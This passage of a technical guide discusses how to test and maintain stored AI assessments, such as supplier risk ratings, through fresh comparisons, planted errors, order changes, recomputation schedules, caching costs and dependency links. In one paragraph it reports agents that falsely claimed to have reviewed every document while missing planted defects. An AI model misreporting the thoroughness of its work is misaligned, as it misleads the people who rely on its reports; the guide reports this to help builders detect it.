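4. Count how often the fresh assessments differ from each other, and how often the stored one differs from a fresh one.

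Suppose two fresh runs differ on 8% of cases, and stored and fresh verdicts differ on 20%. If updating had no effect, the second figure should also be about 8%, because a stored verdict would be like another fresh run. Only the 12-point excess suggests an effect of updating. It doesn't mean that 12% of the stored verdicts are wrong, because the updates may have preserved something that the fresh runs overlooked.

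The excess is also uncertain. If each percentage came from a separate sample of 200 cases, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about 5 to 19 points. With 50 cases each, it would run from about −1 to 25 points, which includes zero.

People then have to check the source record and decide which verdict is right, without knowing which one is stored. In a sample of 200, that means reading 40 files. They should also read some files where the verdicts agree, since a mistake the model makes every time will appear in both.

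Agreement can look high by chance. If 90% of suppliers are rated low-risk, two sets of verdicts that have nothing to do with each other will still agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of cases. Agreement of 80% would then be worse than chance, while with an even split between low and high risk, it would be fairly good. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

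Kappa corrects raw agreement for chance, so it is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance. The correction can be large. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 models on a common set of comparisons and found that about 85% raw agreement with human verdicts corresponded to a kappa of about 0.48.

This test catches any kind of mistake that makes the stored and fresh verdicts differ, but it doesn't show how the mistakes arose or how long they last. It can also miss mistakes that cancel each other out, unless reviewers compare the statements in the record as well as the ratings.

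### How many cases to check

If a share p of the assessments contain inherited errors, the chance that n random checks include at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^n

With p at 10%, 29 checks give a 95% chance. Estimating the rate takes more. For a 95% interval that extends a distance m on either side of the estimate, the approximate number is

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / m²

With p at 10% and m at five percentage points, this gives 139.

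| True error rate | Checks for a 95% chance of including an error | Checks to estimate the rate to within half its size |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 62 |
| 10% | 29 | 139 |
| 5% | 59 | 292 |
| 1% | 299 | 1,522 |

Reviewers can miss errors in a sample. If they catch only 80% of them, an error rate of 10% looks like 8%, and the number of checks needed rises from 29 to 36. Even if 29 careful checks find no errors, the true rate could be almost 10%.

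Small stores need fewer checks. With only 200 suppliers, checking about 82 is enough to estimate the error rate to within five points. Comparing suppliers after 3 updates with suppliers after 30 requires an adequate sample from each group, but it is worth doing because an error rate that rises with the number of updates suggests that the updating itself is causing errors.

### Planting an error

The second test measures how long a known error lasts. Kwon and Jiang and colleagues used this approach in their experiments, and a builder can apply it to copies of real records.

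1. Choose records whose facts someone has checked, and make two copies of each.
2. In one copy, change a fact and adjust the rating to match. For example, change a claim of 200,000 to 2,000,000 and the rating from 30 to 60.
3. Update both copies with the same later documents.
4. After each update, record the difference between the two ratings and whether the false figure is still there.

If the difference between the two copies goes from 30 to 27 to 24.3, the carry-over factor is 0.9. Each update adds the same bias b to both copies, so b cancels out of the difference. Comparing the unaltered copy with fresh assessments gives a rough estimate of b. Real ratings will be more erratic, so the test needs many records or several runs of each. If an error remains when the test ends after 12 updates, the report should give its lifetime as "more than 12". Leaving such cases out would make errors look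 shorter-lived than they are.

Smyth and colleagues' checks on their planted defects are a good example to follow. They confirmed that a model could find each defect when given only the relevant files, that it no longer reported the defect once they had removed it, and that it needed all the files they had listed to find it. For the supplier, the tester should confirm that the model gives different ratings for claims of 200,000 and 2,000,000. Otherwise, the error could seem to have stopped affecting the rating when it had never affected it.

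The planted errors should include some that make a supplier look too safe, some that later documents contradict and some that nothing contradicts. Even then, the test measures only how long these errors last, not how often the model makes such errors by itself. The model's own errors may also be subtler than the planted ones.

### Changing the order

The third test gives the system the same documents in different orders. It works for documents that are dated and make sense on their own.

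1. Take a year of documents for one supplier and divide them into twelve batches.
2. Run the series of updates in the original order, in reverse and in several random orders.
3. Run the original order several times as well.
4. Compare the spread of final ratings across orders with the spread across repeats.

If five random orders produce final ratings between 35 and 60, while five repeats of one order stay within four points of each other, the order affects the rating. Repeating a single order would not reveal this. Norman and colleagues found that two models, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, repeated their own verdicts with a reliability above 0.95 but clearly favored answers in one position.

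The test detects when first impressions bias later readings and when early facts drop out of the record. It doesn't show which order leads to the right rating. It also misses any error that occurs in every order, such as misreading the letter no matter when it arrives.

### Swapping the stored verdict

The fourth test measures how strongly the old rating pulls the new one.

1. Leave the statements in the record and the new documents unchanged.
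2. Replace the stored rating with 20 or 80, chosen at random.
3. Run one update and record the new rating.
4. Repeat this on many records, and divide the difference between the two average results by 60, the gap between the planted ratings.

If the new ratings average 34 after a stored 20 and 52 after a stored 80, the carry-over factor for an error in the rating alone is (52 − 34) / (80 − 20) = 0.3. Using both high and low stored ratings avoids a weakness of Kapetanovic and colleagues' random-score experiment, in which every prior score was a failing one.

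The test needs two versions. In the first, the prompt includes the full source record, so the result should be close to zero, and anything higher is anchoring. The second is an ordinary update, where a higher result can be reasonable.

A false statement about the claim has the same effect under both ratings, so this test can't detect it. The test may also understate how much a real rating influences the model, because a random 80 doesn't fit the statements beside it and the model may discount it. If an error in the rating alone fades quickly but a planted false statement lasts for many updates, the builder should focus on checking the statements rather than hiding the rating.

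### Why stable and fluent assessments can be wrong

A stable rating doesn't show that a system is reliable, because a system that ignored every new document could also keep a rating at 60 through a year of updates. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested both whether models keep a verdict when they should and whether they change it when they should. Seven models judged whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. Some edits to the claims changed only the style, while others changed which verdict was correct, according to human annotators. With the verdict cutoffs set to make the models about equally stable, the models kept their verdict after 94.5% of the style edits but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that should have changed it.

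They were worse at noticing when a claim became more forceful than when it covered more situations. Changing "in this basin" to "in all basins" makes a claim cover more situations, and adding "substantially and consistently" makes it more forceful. A claim in a supplier's file might also become more forceful, changing from "we may need more time to pay" to "we will not be able to pay on time".

A builder can run the same kind of check on a supplier rating. Rewording an invoice should not change the rating, and changing a claim from 200,000 to 2,000,000 should raise it. Both tests are necessary, because a model that never changes its rating passes the first and a model that reacts to every edit passes the second.

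Good prose is not a reliable sign of accuracy, and people choosing between texts may respond to their form. Chen and colleagues found that a program using only surface features predicted 67.4% of the choices in one widely used set of human votes. This doesn't prove that form caused the votes, since better answers may also look different.

An agent's claim to be thorough, such as "I reviewed all 31 documents", should also be given no weight unless it matches the log. In Smyth and colleagues' tests, agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the planted defects, while agents that had opened every file missed 32.4%.

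### Benchmarks of outdated memory

Public benchmarks test a related ability, noticing that a stored fact is no longer true. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) contains 400 scenarios in which a later message makes an earlier one outdated without directly contradicting it. In one, a user who cycles to work mentions months later that they have broken a leg. The benchmark includes direct questions about whether the old fact still holds, questions that wrongly assume it does, and requests for help that depend on the new situation.

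The best existing model tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered correctly 55.2% of the time. In the easier scenarios, where both messages concerned the same fact, its answers reflected the change in 92% of cases when it was asked directly. When the question assumed the old fact, its answers avoided that assumption in only 30% of cases. A supplier system could fail in the same way if someone asks it to "summarize the risks from the 2,000,000 claim" after a correction.

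Chao and colleagues also examined LightMem, the best existing memory tool in their test. When new evidence arrived, LightMem's top three matches included the outdated entry in 60.5% of cases, but it marked only 3.3% of those entries for an update. Their own prototype checks old entries for conflicts whenever new evidence arrives. It scored 68.0% with GPT-4o-mini, which scored 8.7% on its own.

Other benchmarks isolate different steps. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026) tests whether a model uses a correction when the search also returns the outdated fact. MemoryAgentBench includes a test of whether a system discards facts the user has withdrawn. *CMI-Mem* (2026) notes that some of its questions reward answers that follow a planted fact over real-world knowledge, so the scores don't measure memory management alone.

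Most of these tests check whether a system gives the latest value. *Suggested Change Is a Separate Test for Memory-Retirement Gates* (2026) points out that they don't check whether the system had enough evidence to delete the earlier value. A system that accepts every new message could do well on these tests and still delete a correct claim because of a rumor.

Repeated updating also gets little attention. Colaco and Lahjouji compared ten existing benchmarks and found that seven don't measure repeated compression. They propose one that does. It also requires a system to predict which facts it has kept, so that the system's confidence can be compared with what it actually kept.

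Benchmarks of outdated facts, such as STALE, also start from something that was once true. The supplier's claim was never for 2,000,000, and no later document gives the right amount, so a system could get a perfect score on STALE and still never correct that figure.

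## Deciding when to recompute

A recomputation gives the model another chance to read the supplier's letter correctly, but rereading the whole file every month gets expensive. A builder can recompute every time, on a schedule, when an event casts doubt on the stored assessment, or only for the statements that a change affects. Most systems will need a mixture, because scheduled recomputation eventually reaches errors that nothing in the new data reveals, while a trigger lets the system respond at once to a correction that might otherwise wait months.

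### What each policy costs in reading

Suppose a file receives 50 batches of documents, each 10,000 tokens long. The table leaves out the stored summaries, which are short.

| Policy | Calculation | Tokens read |
|---|---|---|
| Update every time | 50 × 10,000 | 0.5 million |
| Recompute once, after a correction at batch 30 | (49 + 30) × 10,000 | 0.79 million |
| Recompute every tenth time | (45 + 10 + 20 + 30 + 40 + 50) × 10,000 | 1.95 million |
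| Recompute every time | (1 + 2 + ... + 50) × 10,000 | 12.75 million |

With 100 batches, updating would take twice as much reading as before, and recomputing every time would take about four times as much. The total for recomputing every tenth time would more than triple, to 6.4 million tokens, so the reading required by a fixed schedule also grows faster than the file.

Caching can change this comparison because, when several prompts begin with the same text, the provider can save the model's internal calculations for that text and reuse them. The model still works from the whole source record, so the result is a true recomputation. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* lists Claude Fable 5.2 at $8 per million tokens of ordinary input, $10 for input saved for five minutes, $16 for input saved for an hour, and $0.20 for input read from the cache.

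At these prices, and ignoring the cost of the model's output, updating costs $4 and recomputing every time costs $102 without caching. Caching lowers the cost of recomputing to $7.45, because each recomputation reads the old batches from the cache and saves only the new one. Over the whole series, reading 12.25 million tokens costs $2.45 and saving 0.5 million costs $5.

This works only if each batch arrives before the cache expires. A team following a crisis at the supplier hour by hour could afford to recompute every time, but if a file gets one batch a month, the cache will expire between batches. Caching can still help when a system makes several fresh assessments in a row. Five runs over all 500,000 tokens cost $20 at the ordinary price, or $5.40 if the first run caches the text and the other four reuse it. Scheduled recomputations can also often wait a few hours, which can lower the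 price. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists discounts of 30% for eligible requests with a two-hour completion window and 40% for those with an eight-hour window.

The saved text has to match the start of the new prompt exactly. OpenAI warns that compacting earlier content can prevent reuse from the first changed token onward. The documents should therefore stay in a fixed order, with new ones at the end. If someone corrects a document in the first batch, the model has to process nearly the whole file again at full price. Shuffling the documents between runs to vary which ones are in the middle also loses most of the saving.

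### Choosing an interval

Suppose every T-th assessment is a recomputation and the rest are updates. Let C be the extra cost of a recomputation, including any human checking, and let d be the rise in expected loss with each update. If a recomputation removes all the errors, the expected loss is 0 right after it, then d, then 2d, and so on up to (T − 1) × d. The average cost per assessment is

C / T + d × (T − 1) / 2

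A longer interval lowers the first term and raises the second. The total is lowest when C / T² = d / 2, which gives

T = √(2C / d)

If 1% of updates add a lasting error, and each error costs $2 at every later update, then d is 0.01 × $2 = $0.02. Rereading 500,000 tokens costs $4, so C is $4 and the best interval is √(2 × 4 / 0.02) = 20 updates.

| Interval | Recomputing, per assessment | Errors, per assessment | Total |
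|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $0.80 | $0.04 | $0.84 |
| 10 | $0.40 | $0.09 | $0.49 |
| 20 | $0.20 | $0.19 | $0.39 |
| 40 | $0.10 | $0.39 | $0.49 |
| 80 | $0.05 | $0.79 | $0.84 |

Halving or doubling the best interval raises the total by only about a quarter. Because the best interval depends on the square root of d, an estimate of d has to be wrong by a factor of four to put the interval off by a factor of two. Rough estimates are therefore good enough, which helps because few builders can say precisely how much harm a wrong rating does.

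The formula assumes that errors arrive at a steady rate, last until the next recomputation and have costs that add up. If they fade with a carry-over factor of a, the expected loss levels off at d / (1 − a) instead of rising forever. With a at 0.95, it levels off at $0.40 per update, and the best interval lengthens to about 33. With a at 0.9, it levels off at $0.20, and no schedule is worth $4 a time. In general, a schedule pays only if

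C < d / (1 − a)²

The right-hand side is the most that one recomputation can save. Recomputing removes a loss of d / (1 − a) per update, which then builds up again. In this example, the limit is a carry-over factor of about 0.93. But a false statement that nothing contradicts has a factor of 1, so a builder shouldn't give up scheduled recomputation just because errors in the rating fade quickly.

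C grows with the record. At $0.08 per batch, the best interval is about 9 when the record has 10 batches, 20 when it has 50, and 40 when it has 200. This suggests recomputing often in the early months and less often later. If updates do more damage as the record grows, d also rises, and the intervals should lengthen more slowly or not at all.

The formula also assumes that a recomputation gets everything right. In Kapetanovic and colleagues' compliance test, about two-thirds of the old errors remained after a blind second look. If the same were true here, recomputing could avoid only a third of d, and the best interval would be about 35.

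### Events that justify a recomputation

Some events make an error more likely or more expensive, so the system shouldn't wait for the next scheduled date.

| Event | Reason | What to recompute |
|---|---|---|
| Someone corrects or withdraws a source | Stored statements may rest on false evidence | The statements that depend on it, then the verdict |
| New evidence contradicts a stored statement | One of them is wrong or out of date | The statement, from both original documents |
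| The rubric changes | The old verdict followed different instructions | Every verdict under the old rubric |
| The model changes | The new model may judge differently | A random sample first |
| The record outgrows its limit | The next compression will drop evidence | The whole record, with a decision about what to keep |
| Stored and fresh verdicts differ more than two fresh ones do | Updating is probably causing errors | The group of files where the excess appears |
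| A deadline passes or a time window moves | A statement can become false without any new document | That statement |
| A serious decision depends on the verdict | An error now costs much more | The whole assessment, with a person checking the main sources |

For a single decision, recomputing is worthwhile when q × W is greater than C, where q is the chance that recomputing would correct an important error, W is the cost of acting on that error, and C is the cost of recomputing. If C is $4 and q is only 1%, recomputing is worthwhile whenever a wrong decision would cost more than $400. Wrongly ending a contract with a supplier would easily cost more than that.

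Contradictions are harder to recognize, because new evidence often concerns the same subject as an old statement without affecting it. In *TRACE* (2026), a scanner proposes pairs of statements that might conflict, and a verifier checks each pair against the original observations and their dates. For example, a confirmed change of destination can invalidate a recommendation for the old destination, while a later conversation about train travel doesn't invalidate an itinerary. *PACMI* (2026) also follows the effects on earlier decisions, such as when a hotel that an agent recommended turns out to be sold out.

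A change of rubric adds no documents, so a system that recomputes only when new text arrives won't respond to it. *MemShift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested such changes. The researchers simulated a year of a person's emails, calendar entries and other records, and had a model store 48 facts about the person. Six of these depended on the person's own definitions. For example, an "important contact" was someone with at least a certain number of one-off meetings in a recent period. The researchers then revised some records, deleted others or changed the definitions.

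They separated noticing a change from getting the new value right. If m is the share of changed items that the system misses, r is the share of noticed items that it gets right, and u is the share of missed items that happen to be right anyway, then

share correct = (1 − m) × r + m × u

When a definition changed, a system that never detected such changes got 7.5% of the affected values right. Another system detected nearly every change but recomputed the values with a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, and got 6.7% right. When exact rules in software recomputed the values, all of them were right. A trigger's usefulness therefore depends on how accurate the recomputation is. If the supplier's new rubric counts late deliveries in the past 90 days, software should do the counting.

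Changing the model did less harm than changing the definitions. In the main tests, at least 97% of correct answers stayed correct after the model changed, and 32 of the 41 that failed were based on definitions. A new model is therefore a reason to test the judgments it will have to make, but not necessarily to recompute every file.

### Recomputing only what a change affects

If someone corrects the supplier's letter, software can follow the stored links to statement 1 and the rating, and it does not need to reopen the delivery log.

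*MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a strict order for this work. Software first withdraws everything that depends on the changed source. It then rebuilds the withdrawn items, starting with those that others depend on, and returns an item to use only if the item and everything it needs have passed their checks. Withdrawing first leaves temporary gaps, but it stops agents from acting on the old items during the repair. Repairing only the items judged worth repairing recovered 91 to 94% of what repairing everything would have, at 57 to 76% of the cost.

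Wang and colleagues compared the cost and safety of several policies for their simulated publishing assistant. The last column covers items that became unsafe because something they depended on had failed.

| Policy | Checks per item | Unsafe items published |
|---|---|---|
| Check everything again | 1.00 | 0% |
| Withdraw every stored verdict after any failure | 0.83 | 0.3% |
| Withdraw only verdicts linked to the failure | 0.63 | 0.3% |
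| Keep separate facts without links | 0.27 | 62% |

Withdrawing every verdict was as safe as following the links, but took about a third more checks. The difference would probably be larger in a live system, because failures would keep occurring and the assistant would check almost everything. Wang and colleagues also tried withdrawing only verdicts about items that shared a stored fact with the failed one. This worked for items one step away from the failure, but the assistant still published 46 to 57% of the unsafe items further away.

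Partial recomputation also avoids unrelated changes to the record. In *Keep Your Receipts*, Choudhary (2026) had Claude Sonnet build a network of facts and summaries from 300 medical abstracts, 61 of which came from retracted papers. Two builds from the same abstracts differed in 29,475 items, while removing the retracted papers changed only 6,248. A full rebuild would therefore have introduced many unrelated changes, and comparing the old and new networks would not have shown which changes the retractions caused.

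Choudhary instead had the model list the evidence for each item when it created the item. A list could contain several sets of evidence, each supposedly sufficient on its own. When a source disappeared, software kept the item if at least one set was still complete. In a network of 24,381 items, this step took at most 21 milliseconds.

To check the lists, Choudhary removed the evidence and asked the model five times whether it would still reach the same conclusion. When each summary had a single list, the list was wrong about two-thirds of the time, and almost all of the errors favored keeping a summary that had lost its support. That figure comes from only 28 summaries, and ten further random retractions gave an error rate of 41%. When the model listed evidence for each sentence, the lists were right for all the affected sentences after the retractions and for 88% after another kind of deletion.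 Software could then keep 33 of 35 affected summaries and remove only their unsupported sentences.

### Influence that no link records

Statement 3 in the supplier's record suggests that the supplier is short of cash, citing two requests for early payment. The model may have found those requests suspicious partly because it had just read about a claim of 2,000,000. If so, correcting the claim should also prompt a review of statement 3, but the record doesn't link the two.

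Gaps like this are hard to avoid. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) notes that models write new memories with old ones in the prompt, so a summary can carry over a detail from an earlier summary without the store recording it. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) warns that a model's citations may cover only part of a memory's history.

Some relevant documents don't yet exist when the model writes the link. In Xu and colleagues' tests, links based on the model's citations missed 16.9% of changed items after records were revised and 32.4% after definitions changed. Most of the misses involved records that became relevant later or dropped out of a time window. Similarly, the model can't link a statement such as "no open claims" to a future claim that would make it false. The link should therefore include the search behind the statement, such as "all claims in the file on 31 January", so that software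 can repeat it.

Linking each item to a whole category of records caught nearly every change, but it also marked more than 99% of the unchanged items for recomputation, which amounts to recomputing almost everything.

Missing links do more damage in long chains. If each link is missing with probability p, a correction reaches an item n links away with probability (1 − p)^n. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, removing 1% of the links left 17.7% of the affected items in use, and removing 5% left 61.8%. The formula gives similar figures for a chain of 19 links, although real chains vary in length. When Wang and colleagues removed 5% of their links, the assistant published only 5.8% of the unsafe items, probably because the chains in that test were much shorter.

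Software can also log the full prompt whenever the model writes a statement. The log includes every earlier statement that could have influenced the new one, but it is much broader than the model's list. A builder could use the list for routine corrections and the log after serious errors. The log doesn't help much if the model rewrites the whole record every month, since every later version then depends on the first.

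### Learned revision policies

Researchers in language processing have trained models to decide when to revisit earlier work. A program that labels words as they arrive may label "alert" as a noun in "the alert", then have to change it to an adjective if the next word is "citizens". The simplest solution is to relabel the whole sentence after every word. *The Road to Quality is Paved with Good Revisions* (2023) distinguishes a policy for when to recompute from a policy for when and what to revise. Even a good policy for when to recompute can waste computation, because recomputing may change nothing.

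*TAPIR* (Kahardipraja, Madureira and Schlangen, 2023) uses two models. A fast one labels each new word, and a second one can relabel all the words so far. After each word, a controller estimates the probability that the earlier labels need revision. If this probability reaches a threshold, the second model recomputes the labels. A threshold of 0 means recomputing after every word, and a threshold of 1 means never.

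With the threshold at 0.5, the system was about 4.5 times as fast as relabeling the sentence after every word. Its scores on complete sentences were roughly one to four points lower. It left most correct labels unchanged, but many of its revisions were unnecessary.

Training the controller required examples of when to revise, and no such data existed. Kahardipraja and colleagues therefore ran another model on longer and longer beginnings of each sentence and recorded every point where its earlier labels changed. *Revising with a Backward Glance* (2023) points out that these examples may be too specific to that model. It also describes a system called HEAR, whose training compares early labels with the final correct ones, but this can count a label as a mistake even if it was reasonable given the words so far.

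A builder could try the same idea on old supplier files by making an update and several fresh assessments for each month, then training a classifier to predict when the updated rating will differ from the average fresh rating by more than ten points. These language systems worked on single sentences, so the method would need to be tested on supplier files. It also couldn't replace scheduled fresh assessments, because the classifier needs some sign of trouble in its input, and an error like the misread letter may give none.

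### Rebuilding a precomputed memory

Some systems store a model's internal state instead of text. *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (Shepard, 2026) studied cartridges, which are compact states trained to make a model answer as if the original documents were in its prompt. A cartridge contains no text to edit, so keeping it current means retraining it.

Shepard began with one patient's medical record and added another at each of 13 steps. A fresh build trains a new cartridge on all the records. A warm rebuild continues from the previous cartridge, much as an update continues from the previous assessment. It can also replay some of the training data from earlier records.

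| Method | Accuracy after 13 steps | Computing time for the last step |
|---|---|---|
| Never updated | 35.0% | – |
| Warm rebuild, no replay | 37.5% | 0.34 GPU-hours |
| Warm rebuild, half the old data replayed | 51.8% | 2.62 GPU-hours |
| Warm rebuild, all the old data replayed | 52.5% | 5.35 GPU-hours |
| Fresh build | 46.4% | 5.03 GPU-hours |

Without replay, rebuilding the cartridge 13 times was not measurably better than never updating it. Each round of training used only the newest record, and the cartridge gradually lost information about the others. To rule out a bad starting point as the cause, Shepard also trained a cartridge from the same initial state on all the records. The series without replay fell behind this cartridge too.

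With half the old data replayed, the cartridge did at least roughly as well as a fresh build and took about half the computing time. The test could reliably detect only gaps of about ten points or more, so the warm rebuilds' apparent lead over the fresh build may be due to chance. The series with and without replay looked alike through the fourth step, so a short trial would have missed the problem. The experiment used one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, and did not test replaying less than half the data.

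The nearest equivalent for a text record would be to include some of the old documents in each update. With 50 batches, rereading half of the old documents every time would take about 6.6 million tokens. Shepard's results make this worth trying, but the same fraction may not work because training a cartridge is different from rereading a file.

Shepard also tested corrections as an interim measure between rebuilds. The model received a 6,000-token text with one outdated fact, a one-sentence correction, and a question that required combining two facts. Shepard kept only questions that the model answered incorrectly from the outdated text and correctly from a corrected version. The model used the correction on about a third of these questions. When the prompt contained 512 updates, only one of which mattered, it used the correction on 9% of them. Padding of the same length lowered the rate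 much less, so competing updates caused most of the drop. Retrieving only the most relevant updates raised the rate to 23.5%.

Corrections worked much better when they included the question they answered. The model then used them more than 92% of the time, at least when the prompt contained one correction. For the supplier, this would mean writing "How large is the customer's claim? Verified answer: 200,000" instead of "the claim is for 200,000". But the model also adopted a false answer in 88% of cases when the correction included the question, so a system that uses this wording has to control who can write corrections.

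Shepard recommends rebuilding when the facts change and, until the rebuild is done, serving only a few corrections, with only the newest for each fact. In a text record, software can do better by replacing the wrong statement, so the model never receives the old figure alongside the new one.

### When recomputing cannot help

Recomputing an assessment may be impossible without the source record. In Zhao and colleagues' tests on two benchmarks, repairing everything possible restored 48.8% and 35.6% of the candidate items after a correction, but only 24.6% and 5.5% after a deletion. Many items could not be rebuilt without the deleted source.

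The right response depends on the reason for the deletion. If the customer asked the company to erase the letter, the statements based on it may have to be deleted too. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, describes how a deleted fact can persist in an older summary, and common memory designs have no way to detect this. Ohrimenko (2026), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, found that models failed to delete information on request, even when their replies indicated that they had forgotten it. Removing the messages that matched the request was not enough, because later messages depended on them. Copies may also survive outside the visible record. *Forget the Lineage* reports that one version of mem0 writes the text of deleted memories into a history table. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026), another survey, treats reliably removing everything derived from a deleted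 source as an open problem.

If the letter was deleted only because its storage period ended, the company can keep statement 1 but should note that nobody can check it against the letter any more. Someone can ask the customer for a copy or look for the amount in the supplier's accounts. Meanwhile, the model can rate the supplier with and without the statement. If the ratings are 60 and 30, the decision depends heavily on a figure nobody can verify. It is better to check every statement that cites a document shortly before the document is due for deletion.

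An error that the model makes every time needs a different remedy. The first step is to find out whether the model lacks evidence or ability. In Xu and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 5.5 got 50.0% of the changed definition-based values right from a selection of records and 91.8% right when it received all the relevant ones. Qwen3.5-9B got only 7.1% right even with all of them. When it instead wrote a short program for each definition and software ran the program on structured records, its accuracy on these values after revisions to the records rose by 57 points, compared with 83 points for exact rules. However, the programs sometimes returned values from deleted records.

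A better scan, a text search or a model from another family may be enough to get the right figure from the supplier's letter. Otherwise a person has to read the figure. That person's correction should go into the source record, next to the letter, with a name and a date. If it goes only into the stored assessment, the next recomputation won't include it, and the model may misread the figure as 2,000,000 again.
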